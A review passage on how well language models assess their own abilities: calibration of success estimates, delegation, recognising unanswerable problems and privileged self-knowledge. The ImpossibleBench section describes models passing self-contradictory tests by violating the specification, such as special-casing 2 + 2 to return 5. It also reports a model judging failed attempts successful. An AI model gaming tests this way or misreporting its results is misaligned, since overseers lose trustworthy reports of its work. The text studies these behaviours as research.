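Looking for bugs made all the models less confident. GPT lowered its estimates about equally for good and bad solutions, so its calibration improved but its discrimination did not. A simple statistical correction of its original estimates improved calibration more. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for bad solutions than for good ones, as a useful check should make them do, but the difference was not significant.

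Kaddour and colleagues also asked the models to estimate their chance of success when an attempt was a quarter, half and three-quarters complete. Claude's mean estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, below its actual success rate of 27%. Its estimates fell slightly more on the tasks it solved than on those it failed. GPT's estimates also fell without becoming more informative. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, so its later estimates may have better distinguished the tasks it solved from those it failed.

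The falling confidence seems to conflict with Barkan and colleagues' finding that Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Barkan and colleagues took estimates from the model doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues took them from a separate copy that read a record of the work. Kaddour and colleagues also asked that copy whether there were signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt. The models and tasks differed too, so it isn't clear which of these differences mattered.

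Estimates during a task may often be uninformative partly because models judge the task rather than how the attempt is going. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separated the two by having agents repeatedly try the same tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The agents were small, rather old models, Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Early in an attempt, their confidence distinguished tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail, with an AUROC of about 0.83 for both models. For distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task, the AUROC was only 0.61 for the smaller model and 0.46 for the larger.

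Over whole attempts, this second figure rose to 0.65 for both models. Counting the steps taken so far, and expecting failure when there had been many, gave 0.75 and 0.68, presumably because failed attempts tend to run longer. A person supervising such an agent could therefore predict failure better from the step count than by asking the agent how the work was going.

### Small and large models on terminal tasks

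*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) compared GLM-5.2, a leading open model, with two small ones. The models had to complete tasks, such as configuring a server or repairing a program, by typing commands into a terminal. Before starting each task, the model estimated its chance of success from the description alone. The tasks came from two benchmarks, TBLite, which has 100 tasks, and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89. The "predicted" columns add the published overconfidence to the published success rate.

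| Model | TBLite: solved | Predicted | Terminal-Bench 2.1: solved | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 percentage points on TBLite, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder benchmark, the figures were 15, 24 and 41. The hard-easy effect appears here too, but it is small, because the models' predicted success rates fell almost as much as their actual ones. The predictions evidently reflected the greater difficulty of the second set of tasks, and were wrong mainly because they overestimated the models' general level of ability.

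Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks. It solved more TBLite tasks than Qwen3.5-9B, but its average prediction of success was slightly lower. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that a model's predictions of success don't necessarily rise with its ability.

The averages don't show how large the errors were on some tasks. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success on a task about authentication for a network connection. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. On another task, Qwen's estimate was a sensible 18%, and it succeeded once in 32 attempts. But when it reviewed those attempts, it judged 31 of them successful.

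On TBLite, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21, and the small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40. GLM-5.2 solves 73% of these tasks, and predicting a 73% chance of success on every task would score about 0.20. The same method would score about 0.25 for the small models. A record of these models' past results would therefore have predicted their success at least as well as their own estimates for each task, even though the record does not show which tasks are hard.

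### Solving a problem or passing it on

Researchers can also ask a model to decide whether to attempt a task, instead of asking for a percentage. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had models choose whether to solve each of 490 maths problems or delegate it to a stronger system. The set contained 300 school word problems, 100 competition-style problems and 90 problems from AIME, a difficult contest for US high-school students. The models came from six families, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, and had no special training for this choice.

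Every model chose to attempt more problems than it got right in a separate test, and some chose to attempt nearly all of them. Yang and colleagues treat this as consistent with overconfidence, but a perfectly calibrated model could produce the same result. If it had an 80% chance of solving each problem and nothing to lose by trying, it would reasonably attempt them all and get about 80% right. The models also wrote a short analysis before deciding, so some may have already begun solving the problem.

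It is more informative to check whether the models delegated the right problems. Yang and colleagues did this for six small open models, counting a maths problem as solvable if the model got it right at least once in five attempts. Their measure builds on the F1 score, which for delegation is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of delegated problems that the model couldn't solve, and recall is the share of unsolvable problems that it delegated. Yang and colleagues combine precision and recall into an F1 score for the decision to delegate, do the same for the decision to solve, and average the two F1 scores. A model that can solve 80% of the problems but never delegates scores 0.44.

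Four Qwen3 models scored between 0.49 and 0.53, so their choices contained very little information. Two OLMo2 models scored 0.67 and 0.74. They chose to solve noticeably fewer problems than the Qwen3 models, which shows that the tendency to try everything varies between model families. Training can improve these decisions considerably, as a later section describes.

For one of the Qwen3 models, Yang and colleagues also compared ways of measuring confidence without extra training. Methods that used only the question scored at most 0.57. The best method that used one generated answer scored 0.76, and checking whether five answers agreed scored 0.78. Unlike in the software tasks, self-assessment was much more accurate after the model attempted an answer. This is probably because these methods measured how firmly the model settled on an answer, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a model to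 judge a finished solution.

Estimates made from the question alone are sometimes much better. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to estimate its chance of solving competition maths problems before it answered them. The AUROC was 0.86 on the 329 of 423 test problems for which it gave a usable estimate. The problems varied widely in difficulty, which makes it easier to tell those the model will solve from those it won't. gpt-oss-120b is a reasoning model, so it may also have worked on the problems before estimating.

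They then used the estimate to save computation. If the model gave itself at least a 70% chance of success, it answered directly, and otherwise it went through several rounds of self-correction. This solved 78.0% of the problems with an average of 45,000 tokens each, while answering everything directly solved only 56.3%. Using self-correction on every problem solved 78.5% with an average of 47,600 tokens, so the estimates saved only about 5% of the computation. Good discrimination saves little computation when most of the problems need self-correction anyway.

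### Asking about effort

Confidence may be the wrong thing to ask models about. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on seven scales. The scales included confidence, how much effort the task had taken, how able the model was to do it, and how pleasant it had been.

Effort and ability usually predicted errors better than confidence did. On hard tasks, the AUROC of each model's best scale was on average 7 to 9 percentage points higher than that of confidence. This somewhat overstates the advantage, because picking the best of seven scales after seeing the results favours scales that did well by chance. But effort was repeatedly the best scale, especially on tasks that required reasoning. Ability and confidence did better than effort on recalling facts, probably because a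 model can produce a false name with as little effort as a true one.

Effort ratings still predicted errors after Bhattacharyya and colleagues controlled for the length of questions and answers, which could also affect the ratings. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, so the ratings seem to depend partly on the model. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found effort better calibrated than confidence, but that result is harder to interpret because an effort rating of 3 out of 10 doesn't mean the model gives itself a 70% chance of being right.

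All these ratings came after the answer. To test whether considering effort also helps before answering, Bhattacharyya and colleagues let six models decline hard questions after considering either their confidence or the effort required. The table shows the percentage of answered questions that each model got right.

| Model | Had to answer | Could decline | Considered confidence | Considered effort |
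|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 mini | 38.5 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.2 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 27.7 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 27.0 |

Asking about effort was clearly better than asking about confidence only for Claude. It was slightly better for DeepSeek, and for the other four models the two differed by less than one percentage point. So the evidence for asking about effort is fairly strong when the model has already answered, but weak when it hasn't.

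Gemini got almost half of these questions wrong but almost never declined to answer, regardless of what it considered first. Yet the ratings it gave before answering helped predict which questions it would get wrong, and considering effort made them more predictive. Its main failure was in what Nelson and Narens call control, which here means using such judgments to decide whether to answer.

### Whether judgements of feasibility are stable

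If a model's estimate of whether it can solve a task reflects its abilities, small changes that leave the task equally difficult should not affect the estimate. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) tested this with four models that are now old. Each model invented 136 problems in science, technology, engineering and medicine that it considered feasible, then confirmed that it could solve them. The researchers made three altered versions of each problem and asked the model to either solve them or mark them as infeasible.

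The models often rejected altered versions of problems they had judged that they could solve. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 rejected 79% of the altered problems, Mistral Large 58% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46%. Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models had judged the originals solvable because they had memorized similar problems, and so had overestimated their reasoning ability.

The alterations changed more than the wording, however. Another model replaced technical terms and changed some relationships in the problem, a translation program put the instructions into German, Spanish or French, and a further step changed every number by about 15%. Such changes can make a problem incoherent, for example if a chemical equation no longer balances or a patient's readings no longer fit any diagnosis. Kale and Nadadur checked only 10% of the altered problems by hand while developing the method, so they may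 have missed some incoherent ones, and some of the rejections may have been correct.

The models also judged the two sets under different instructions. The instructions for the originals asked for problems that the model could solve, while those for the altered versions offered "infeasible" as an option. A model might have rejected some of its own unaltered problems under the second set of instructions. The high rejection rates suggest that these models had no stable estimate of what they could do, but they don't show that memorization was the cause, or whether rewording alone would change a model's judgement. Testing the effect of rewording would require giving the model a paraphrase and the original under the same instructions, then repeating the original to measure how often its answer changes by chance.

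## Recognising that a question has no answer

Some of the altered problems that models rejected in Kale and Nadadur's experiment may have been impossible for anyone to solve. A model that rejects such a problem is correct, even if it knows nothing about its own abilities. Questions can lack an answer for several reasons, and a good reply depends on the reason.

| Reason | Example | Good reply |
|---|---|---|
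| False premise | In what year did Napoleon win the Battle of Waterloo? | He lost it. |
| Missing information | My train left at noon. When will it arrive? | Which train is it? |
| Unknown fact | Is there an odd number that equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does? | Nobody knows. |
| Contradictory requirements | Draw a rectangle with sides of 3 m and 4 m and an area of 15 m². | Those sides give 12 m². |
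| Proof that no solution exists | Give a method for dividing any angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler. | There is no such method. |

No rectangle can have sides of 3 and 4 and an area other than 12, as anyone can check by multiplying. It is also impossible to give a method for trisecting every angle with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge, but this is much harder to see. Mathematicians worked on the problem for about two thousand years before Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no such method exists. Whether a question has an answer also depends on its wording. A request for the method can't be met, but the question "Can every angle be trisected this way?" has an answer, which is no.

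A question about an unknown fact can also become answerable. If someone finds an odd number of the kind described, or proves that none exists, "nobody knows" will no longer be a good reply.

### A judgement about the question or about oneself

If she knows some history, the librarian can correct Napoleon's admirer without judging her own memory, but she has to judge it to decide whether to answer the schoolboy or look at a map.

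A reasoner could therefore be good at spotting faulty questions without knowing which ordinary questions it will get wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways of testing what models know about their knowledge in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*. Some tests use the same list of "known" and "unknown" questions for every model. Others use a separate list for each model, made for example by having it answer each question several times and counting the question as known if enough answers are right. Testing whether a model recognises the gaps in its own knowledge requires a list made for that model.

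Some unanswerable questions do require self-assessment. A language model learns from text that ends at a certain date, so it may not know who won last week's election. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) calls such questions "stale". They have answers, which a newer model might know.

### What Church and Turing ruled out

In 1928, the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that would determine whether any given statement of formal logic is provable. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no such procedure exists.

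A modern version of Turing's argument begins with the assumption that a program H can determine, for any program and any input, whether that program would eventually stop. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. D runs forever if H predicts that the program would stop, and stops if H predicts that it would run forever.

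When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is therefore wrong about D, so no program can do what H was supposed to do. One can also translate any program into a logical statement that is provable exactly when the program stops. A procedure that decided provability for every statement would therefore decide which programs stop, so no such procedure can exist.

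A computer can still find a proof of any statement that has one, by generating all proofs in order of length and checking whether each one proves the statement. If the statement has no proof, the search will never end, and nobody can tell just from how long it has run that it will fail.

The theorem only rules out a procedure that is right about every statement. A procedure can still be right about many statements and return "can't tell" for the rest. Some restricted kinds of statement, such as those that involve only the addition of whole numbers, have a procedure that decides all of them. A reasoner can also recognise most faulty questions without anything like a search through all proofs, for example by noticing that a question about a train doesn't say which train.

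### People and the Moses illusion

People often miss much simpler flaws. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that Noah built the ark. Erickson and Mattson described this error, now called the Moses illusion, in *From Words to Meaning* (1981). Their participants read the questions aloud, so they hadn't skipped the name, and they knew that some questions might contain an error.

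For people to miss the error, the wrong name has to resemble the right one. Moses and Noah are both old men from the Bible with stories about water, but hardly anyone would miss the error if the question named Richard Nixon instead. A common explanation is that people compare a question only roughly with what they remember and answer it if the match is close enough.

Overlooking such an error is often helpful in conversation. Someone who asks about Moses and the ark probably means Noah, and "two" is the information he wants. But the participants had been told to look out for errors, so this can't fully excuse them. The illusion isn't a clear failure of self-assessment either. A person who replies "two" is right that she knows how many animals of each kind went on the ark, but she hasn't noticed that the question names the wrong person.

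### SelfAware

The SelfAware dataset from 2023 became a standard test of whether models recognise unanswerable questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* introduced the dataset, which contains 1,032 questions from websites such as Quora that three reviewers all considered unanswerable. The dataset also includes 2,337 similar questions with answers in Wikipedia. In a sample of 100 unanswerable questions, 27% were matters of taste, 25% lacked a scientific consensus, 23% were philosophical, 15% were about the imagined future and 10% had "too many variables".

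Not all of these questions are clearly unanswerable. One asks whether you would rather go into space or to the bottom of the sea, which most people could answer for themselves. Another asks how long John's $24 will last if he spends "3 or 5 dollar a week", and a sensible reply is eight weeks or just under five.

The score was F1, which here combines precision and recall for declining to answer questions. GPT-4 scored 75.5% on a random sample of 100 questions, and two human volunteers averaged 84.9% on 100 questions. Two people are too few to establish how well people do in general.

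The researchers called this ability self-knowledge, but their own results show why the name is misleading. GPT-4 correctly answered only 42.6% of the answerable questions. Imagine a model with the same knowledge that declines every unanswerable question and also every question it would get wrong. It knows its limits perfectly, but on the full dataset the test would count about 1,340 of its refusals as mistakes:

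F1 = 2 × 1,032 / (2 × 1,032 + 1,340) = 0.61

The model with perfect self-knowledge would therefore score well below GPT-4. A model that declined every question would score 0.47.

Researchers still use SelfAware to measure self-knowledge. In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) tested two small models on 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions from the dataset, before and after training meant to improve their self-knowledge. F1 rose from 56% to 63% for one model and from 62% to 68% for the other. If Kale and Dhami calculated F1 in the usual way, a model that called every question unanswerable would score 67%. For SelfAware, *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports only the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines, so a model that declined every question would score 100%.

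### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets into a much broader test with more than 35,000 questions. Besides stale questions, it covers unknown facts, false premises, matters of opinion and several kinds of missing information. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. For three of the datasets, they took maths and science problems and deleted everything before the final question.

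A small language model judged whether each reply abstained, and it was right on 88% of a sample that people had also marked. The main score was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Scores ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions about unknown facts to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact results are out of date.

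Kirichenko and colleagues got their most surprising result when they compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models their developers had built them from. The reasoning models were better at solving problems but abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even in maths and science, where reasoning training helps most. When one of these models had more room to reason, it gave more right answers, but it abstained no more often on one set of maths problems and less often on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

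Tülu 3, an open model with published versions from each stage of training, shows where such a change can arise. Training on example replies and on people's preferences mostly increased abstention, though not when the question lacked context. Abstention fell in a later stage that rewarded answers a program could verify.

The reasoning models expressed more doubt in their reasoning than in their final answers. Some of that doubt was probably habit, since one of the two models had learned to write "Wait" and criticise itself at length. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, the models also appeared to abstain more often on questions that had answers. Describing in the prompt when the model should abstain was a simpler remedy. It increased abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models without making them abstain much more often on answerable questions.

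### Noticing the flaw and answering anyway

In *ReliableMath*, Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2025) scored what models noticed separately from their final answers. The researchers started with 313 solvable problems, from high-school maths to olympiad level. DeepSeek-R1 rewrote them by removing a necessary condition or adding a contradictory one. Human experts checked the results and kept 1,102 unsolvable problems. The set leaves out famous open problems because there are few of them and models will have been trained on text about them.

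Each model was tested with two prompts. The standard prompt only asked for a solution, while the other allowed the model to call the problem unsolvable or decline to answer. GPT-5 judged whether the model's reasoning had identified the flaw, and a fixed rule checked whether the final answer was "unsolvable". The table gives the results for the unsolvable problems.

| Model | Flaw noted, standard prompt | Answered "unsolvable", standard prompt | Flaw noted, with permission | Answered "unsolvable", with permission |
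|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 0% | 71% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28% | 0% | 43% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 27% | 34% |
| o3-mini | 15% | 0% | 26% | 29% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

With the standard prompt, DeepSeek-R1 noted the flaw in most of the problems but never gave "unsolvable" as its final answer. When told it could, it did so more than half the time, and its success on solvable problems stayed at about 73%. R1-Distill 7B, a much smaller model, solved about 60% of the solvable problems but almost never noticed a flaw, so a model that can solve problems can't necessarily recognise unsolvable ones.

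The zeros probably exaggerate the failure. The standard prompt didn't mention "unsolvable" as a possible answer, so a model that explained the flaw in other words may have received no credit. DeepSeek-R1 also had an advantage, because it had written the problems and helped check that they were unsolvable. GPT-4o answered "unsolvable" more often than it noted the flaw, so some of its correct verdicts may have been guesses.

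Models found contradictions more easily than missing conditions, which they tended to invent. They also wrote much more on unsolvable problems. With the standard prompt, o3-mini used about 1,500 tokens on a solvable problem and 5,000 on an unsolvable one. Like the students who kept choosing between figures, it kept trying to solve problems that had no solution.

Xue and colleagues found that large reasoning models generally did better than ordinary ones when they were allowed to reject a problem, which seems to conflict with AbstentionBench. But AbstentionBench compared models before and after reasoning training, while Xue and colleagues compared models that also differed in other ways. Even in their closest pair, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the training differed in more than maths reasoning. The effect of reasoning training probably depends on what else the training rewards.

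### Signs of recognition during reasoning

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, studied five open reasoning models that were allowed to reply "I don't know". On unanswerable versions of competition problems, they abstained correctly between 17% and 54% of the time. In some wrong replies, the models invented the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge in a problem about buying an appliance. In other attempts, they repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. One such problem used the symbol ⊗ without defining it, and the model kept returning to the missing definition. *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* likewise describes models that treat a flawed problem as sound or get stuck correcting themselves.

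To find out whether the models had recognised the flaw, Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed attempts and asked for an answer. In more than half of the circular attempts, this could produce a correct "I don't know". The models could often also explain what was wrong. But the researchers had asked why the question was unanswerable, which revealed that it had a flaw, so the explanations don't necessarily show that the models had noticed the flaw themselves.

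A probe provides evidence without asking the model a leading question. Liu and colleagues trained a probe on the models' activations to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. It became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and by the end it was right more than 80% of the time for most models. By then, a model may have written at length about the missing information, so the probe may partly be detecting what is already in the text.

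Liu and colleagues monitored a model's activations and encouraged it to abstain when these indicated that the question was unanswerable. Qwen3-14B's abstention rose from 54% to 78% on the unanswerable problems, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell only from 67% to 65%. At least part of the original failure was therefore a failure of control, since the activations contained information that the model could have used to abstain.

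In *More Capable, Less Faithful* (August 2026), Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos tested whether this gap between activations and answers depends on language. They translated the ReliableMath problems into French and Greek and trained probes to predict whether a problem was solvable. They then measured how often a probe's prediction matched the verdict in the model's text. The table gives the agreement on unsolvable problems.

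| Model | Language | Standard prompt | With permission to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | English | 27% | 76% |
| | Greek | 29% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B | English | 51% | 80% |
| | Greek | 51% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 40% | 51% |
| | Greek | 31% | 52% |

Permission made far more difference than language, at least for Gemma and Qwen. It may have led the models to examine the problems more carefully, as well as making them more willing to report a flaw. A single probe trained on all three languages did at least as well as separate probes, so the models seem to represent solvability in much the same way in each language.

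Zoumpoulidi and colleagues treat the probe's prediction as the model's belief and call a mismatch a lack of faithfulness, which goes further than the evidence. They trained the probe on the correct labels, so it shows that the activations contain information about solvability, but it doesn't show that the model believes the problem is unsolvable. Some mismatches will also result from the probe's errors.

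Rejecting more problems isn't always an improvement. Versions of Llama adapted to French or Greek rejected more unsolvable problems in the adapted language than in English, but they also rejected more solvable ones. The adaptation seems to have lowered their threshold for rejecting a problem without clearly improving their ability to recognise unsolvable ones.

### Programming tasks that no honest program can pass

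*ImpossibleBench* (2025) applies the same idea to programming. Its tasks come from two established coding benchmarks, but with tests that contradict the written specification. For example, the specification might ask for a program that adds two numbers, while a test requires 2 + 2 to give 5. A program can pass only by violating the specification, so a good reply would point out the conflict. The models tested include GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1.

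Passing the tests in such a task is a sign that the model cheated, but it may still have noticed the conflict. A program that returns 5 for 2 + 2 and the correct sum for everything else suggests that the model found the contradiction and satisfied the test anyway. These tasks therefore measure how a model responds to an impossible requirement better than they measure whether it recognises one.

### Flaws that mathematicians missed

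Researchers or models made most of the unsolvable maths problems above by deliberately damaging sound ones. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead collects 99 problems that were already flawed when contributors submitted them to a new maths benchmark. Reviewers rejected them because they contained contradictions, lacked assumptions or had no unique answer. A model gets credit only if it identifies the flaw. The table compares how often each model did this with the share of sound graduate-level and research-level problems it solved, averaged over three attempts.

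| Model | Sound problems solved | Flaws identified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 26% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10% | 27% |
| GLM-5 | 10% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 3% |

GLM-5 identified the most flaws, although it solved only a third as many sound problems as Gemini 3 Pro. Qwen3-235B solved almost as many sound problems as GLM-5 but identified hardly any flaws. Newer models with much better results in mathematics have since replaced several of these, but we can't infer from those results how often the newer models would notice such flaws.

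Son and colleagues found that more computation helped models solve sound problems, but they found no similar pattern for detecting flawed ones. Among Qwen3 models, the share of sound problems solved at least once in three attempts rose from 3% for the smallest model to 15% for one with 32 billion parameters. For GPT-OSS-120B, more reasoning raised the share from 19% to 30%. They left the reason for the difference to future research.

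It is also unclear how well people would recognise the flawed problems. Five teams, including olympiad medallists and researchers with PhDs, tried some of the benchmark's sound problems, but not the flawed ones. Presumably, at least the person who wrote each flawed problem had missed its flaw.

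## Whether a reasoner knows itself better than an observer does

The librarian correctly predicts that she can answer a question about the French Revolution but not one about organic chemistry. A colleague who has worked beside her for years might have made the same predictions. Her accuracy is therefore not evidence of privileged access, meaning information about herself that an observer of her behaviour doesn't have.

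Researchers test for privileged access by giving an observer the same questions and the reasoner's past results. The observer and the reasoner then both predict how the reasoner will do on new questions.

advantage = accuracy of the reasoner's predictions − accuracy of the best observer's predictions

A reasoner's judgments about itself are evidence of privileged access only if they are more accurate than an observer's. The comparison needs a good observer, because almost any reasoner would look self-aware next to an observer who knows nothing about it.

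Unless we compare a person's predictions about herself with an observer's, knowing which questions are hard for everyone can look like self-knowledge. Suppose Anna takes a quiz with 50 easy and 50 hard questions. She is confident about all the easy ones and gets 45 right, and doubtful about all the hard ones and gets 15 right. Her AUROC is 0.81, which is higher than that of most models in the earlier sections. But Ben, who has never met her, can also tell easy questions from hard ones, and he would get the same AUROC by predicting that she will get the easy ones right and the hard ones wrong.

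To do better than Ben, Anna would have to pick out some of the 15 hard questions that she can answer or the 5 easy ones that she can't. Even that might not show that she knows herself better than an observer could. If the hard questions she can answer are about sailing, someone who had seen her earlier quizzes could have predicted that she would get them right, so the observer needs her past results.

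### A person's own feeling and other people's results

In *A comparison of three predictors of an individual's memory performance*, Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) predicted how a person would do on a memory test from her own feeling of knowing, other people's feelings of knowing, and how hard people in general found the items. General difficulty was the best predictor, followed by the person's own feeling and then other people's feelings.

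The person's own feeling predicted her results better than other people's feelings did, so it seems to contain some information specific to her. But an observer with a table of how often people get each item right would have predicted her results better than she did. The same was true of Metcalfe and Wiebe's students on insight problems, where a ranking based on the group's results was far more accurate than the students' own rankings.

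The result doesn't require direct access to stored answers. If Koriat is right that the feeling comes from whatever fragments come to mind, the person still has information that nobody else can observe. Adding a person's feeling to a prediction based on general difficulty could also improve the prediction, even though the feeling is the weaker predictor by itself.

### One model predicting another's answers

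Kadavath and colleagues found only small signs that a model's P(IK) was specific to that model. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested this with two larger open models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They fine-tuned each model to predict its own results and the other's on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

When the predictors saw only the question, neither had an advantage in predicting itself. Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen did so with 78.2%. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem because Llama got about 78% of the questions right, so a predictor that always expected it to succeed would have done equally well.

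When the predictors were also given the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, which helps it judge answers from any source.

They then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models, including its own. It judged Qwen3-8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.84 for a version trained only on Qwen3-8B's record. It judged Llama3-70B's answers with an AUROC of 0.85, while Llama's own P(True), without special training, reached 0.58.

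The version trained on eight records had seen about eight times as much data, so the comparison doesn't rule out that Qwen3-8B has private information about itself. But it suggests that such information is less useful than a broad record of what models get right and wrong. If that holds generally, someone deciding whether to trust a model's answer can ask a different model trained to judge this.

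Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, reached a similar conclusion without training any models. They asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could solve problems from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they answered "yes".

Moran and Whiting then compared the models in pairs. If one model predicts that it can solve a problem and another predicts that it can't, the first should do better on that problem if both judge their own abilities accurately. The correlation between these differences in prediction and differences in performance was close to zero, and it disappeared after they controlled for differences in overall ability. Maths appeared to be an exception only because reasoning models had started solving the problems when asked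 whether they could.

The models gave single yes-or-no replies, so one that was 60% sure and one that was 95% sure may have given the same answer. The experiment could therefore have missed small amounts of self-knowledge. If the result holds, a system that sends each question to whichever model claims it can answer will gain little from those claims.

### Questions on which models disagree

Privileged access could also exist but be hard to detect, because models tend to succeed on the same questions. If Gemma's activations contain information about whether Gemma will succeed, they will usually predict Llama's success as well.

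In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this with three small open models. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model given the same question. On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage over the best activations from another model. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems.

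The researchers then scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Each model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but none on maths problems. This difference makes sense if the private information is about stored facts, since models learn different facts in training. The known-name features described earlier are one way a model's activations could reflect what it has learned.

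Choosing these questions also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because whatever Gemma's activations reveal about Gemma's own success is misleading when Llama had the opposite result. The experiment is therefore good evidence that activations contain some information specific to a model, but the 5% is an overestimate of how useful that information would be on ordinary questions. The experiment also needed a probe to extract the information, so the model itself may be unable to report it.

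### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model needs some idea of the truth to predict whether its answer will be right, but not to predict what it will say. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can predict what they will say. For example, a model might be asked for only the second character of how it would continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u".

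Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned other models on 30,000 examples of that model's behaviour. They then tested all the models on new kinds of prompt, without letting them write out any reasoning.

| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
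| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behavior better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one of them being more capable. More training data didn't remove the advantage, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of predictions. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, so it had not simply memorized facts about how it used to behave.

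These results meet the test for privileged access, because the observer had the same questions and thousands of past results. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports that frontier models have privileged access to how they would behave, without explicit training for it. But Binder and colleagues found the advantage only in simple cases. Models could not predict the length of their replies or whether a film review they wrote would be positive. GPT-4o was also slightly better than Llama itself at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?" (76.5% against 74.5%).

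Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, internally working out what it would say and then reporting the second character. This would explain why it fails on long replies, which are too long to work out before it starts writing. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that such a simulation uses privileged access but don't count it as introspection. Introspection in their strong sense requires a model to represent something about its own internal states, while a simulation only has to produce the same answer again.

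If Binder and colleagues' result holds, a model can find out some things about its own behaviour that other models can't learn from examples. That doesn't mean it can tell whether its answers are right. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia could correctly predict that the second letter of its answer would be "y".

### Noticing an injected concept

Lindsey tested whether a model has access to its internal states by changing them. He recorded the model's activations when it was asked to talk about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the resulting pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an "injected thought". Nothing in that conversation mentioned the word, so an observer who could only read the text could not have known about the injection.

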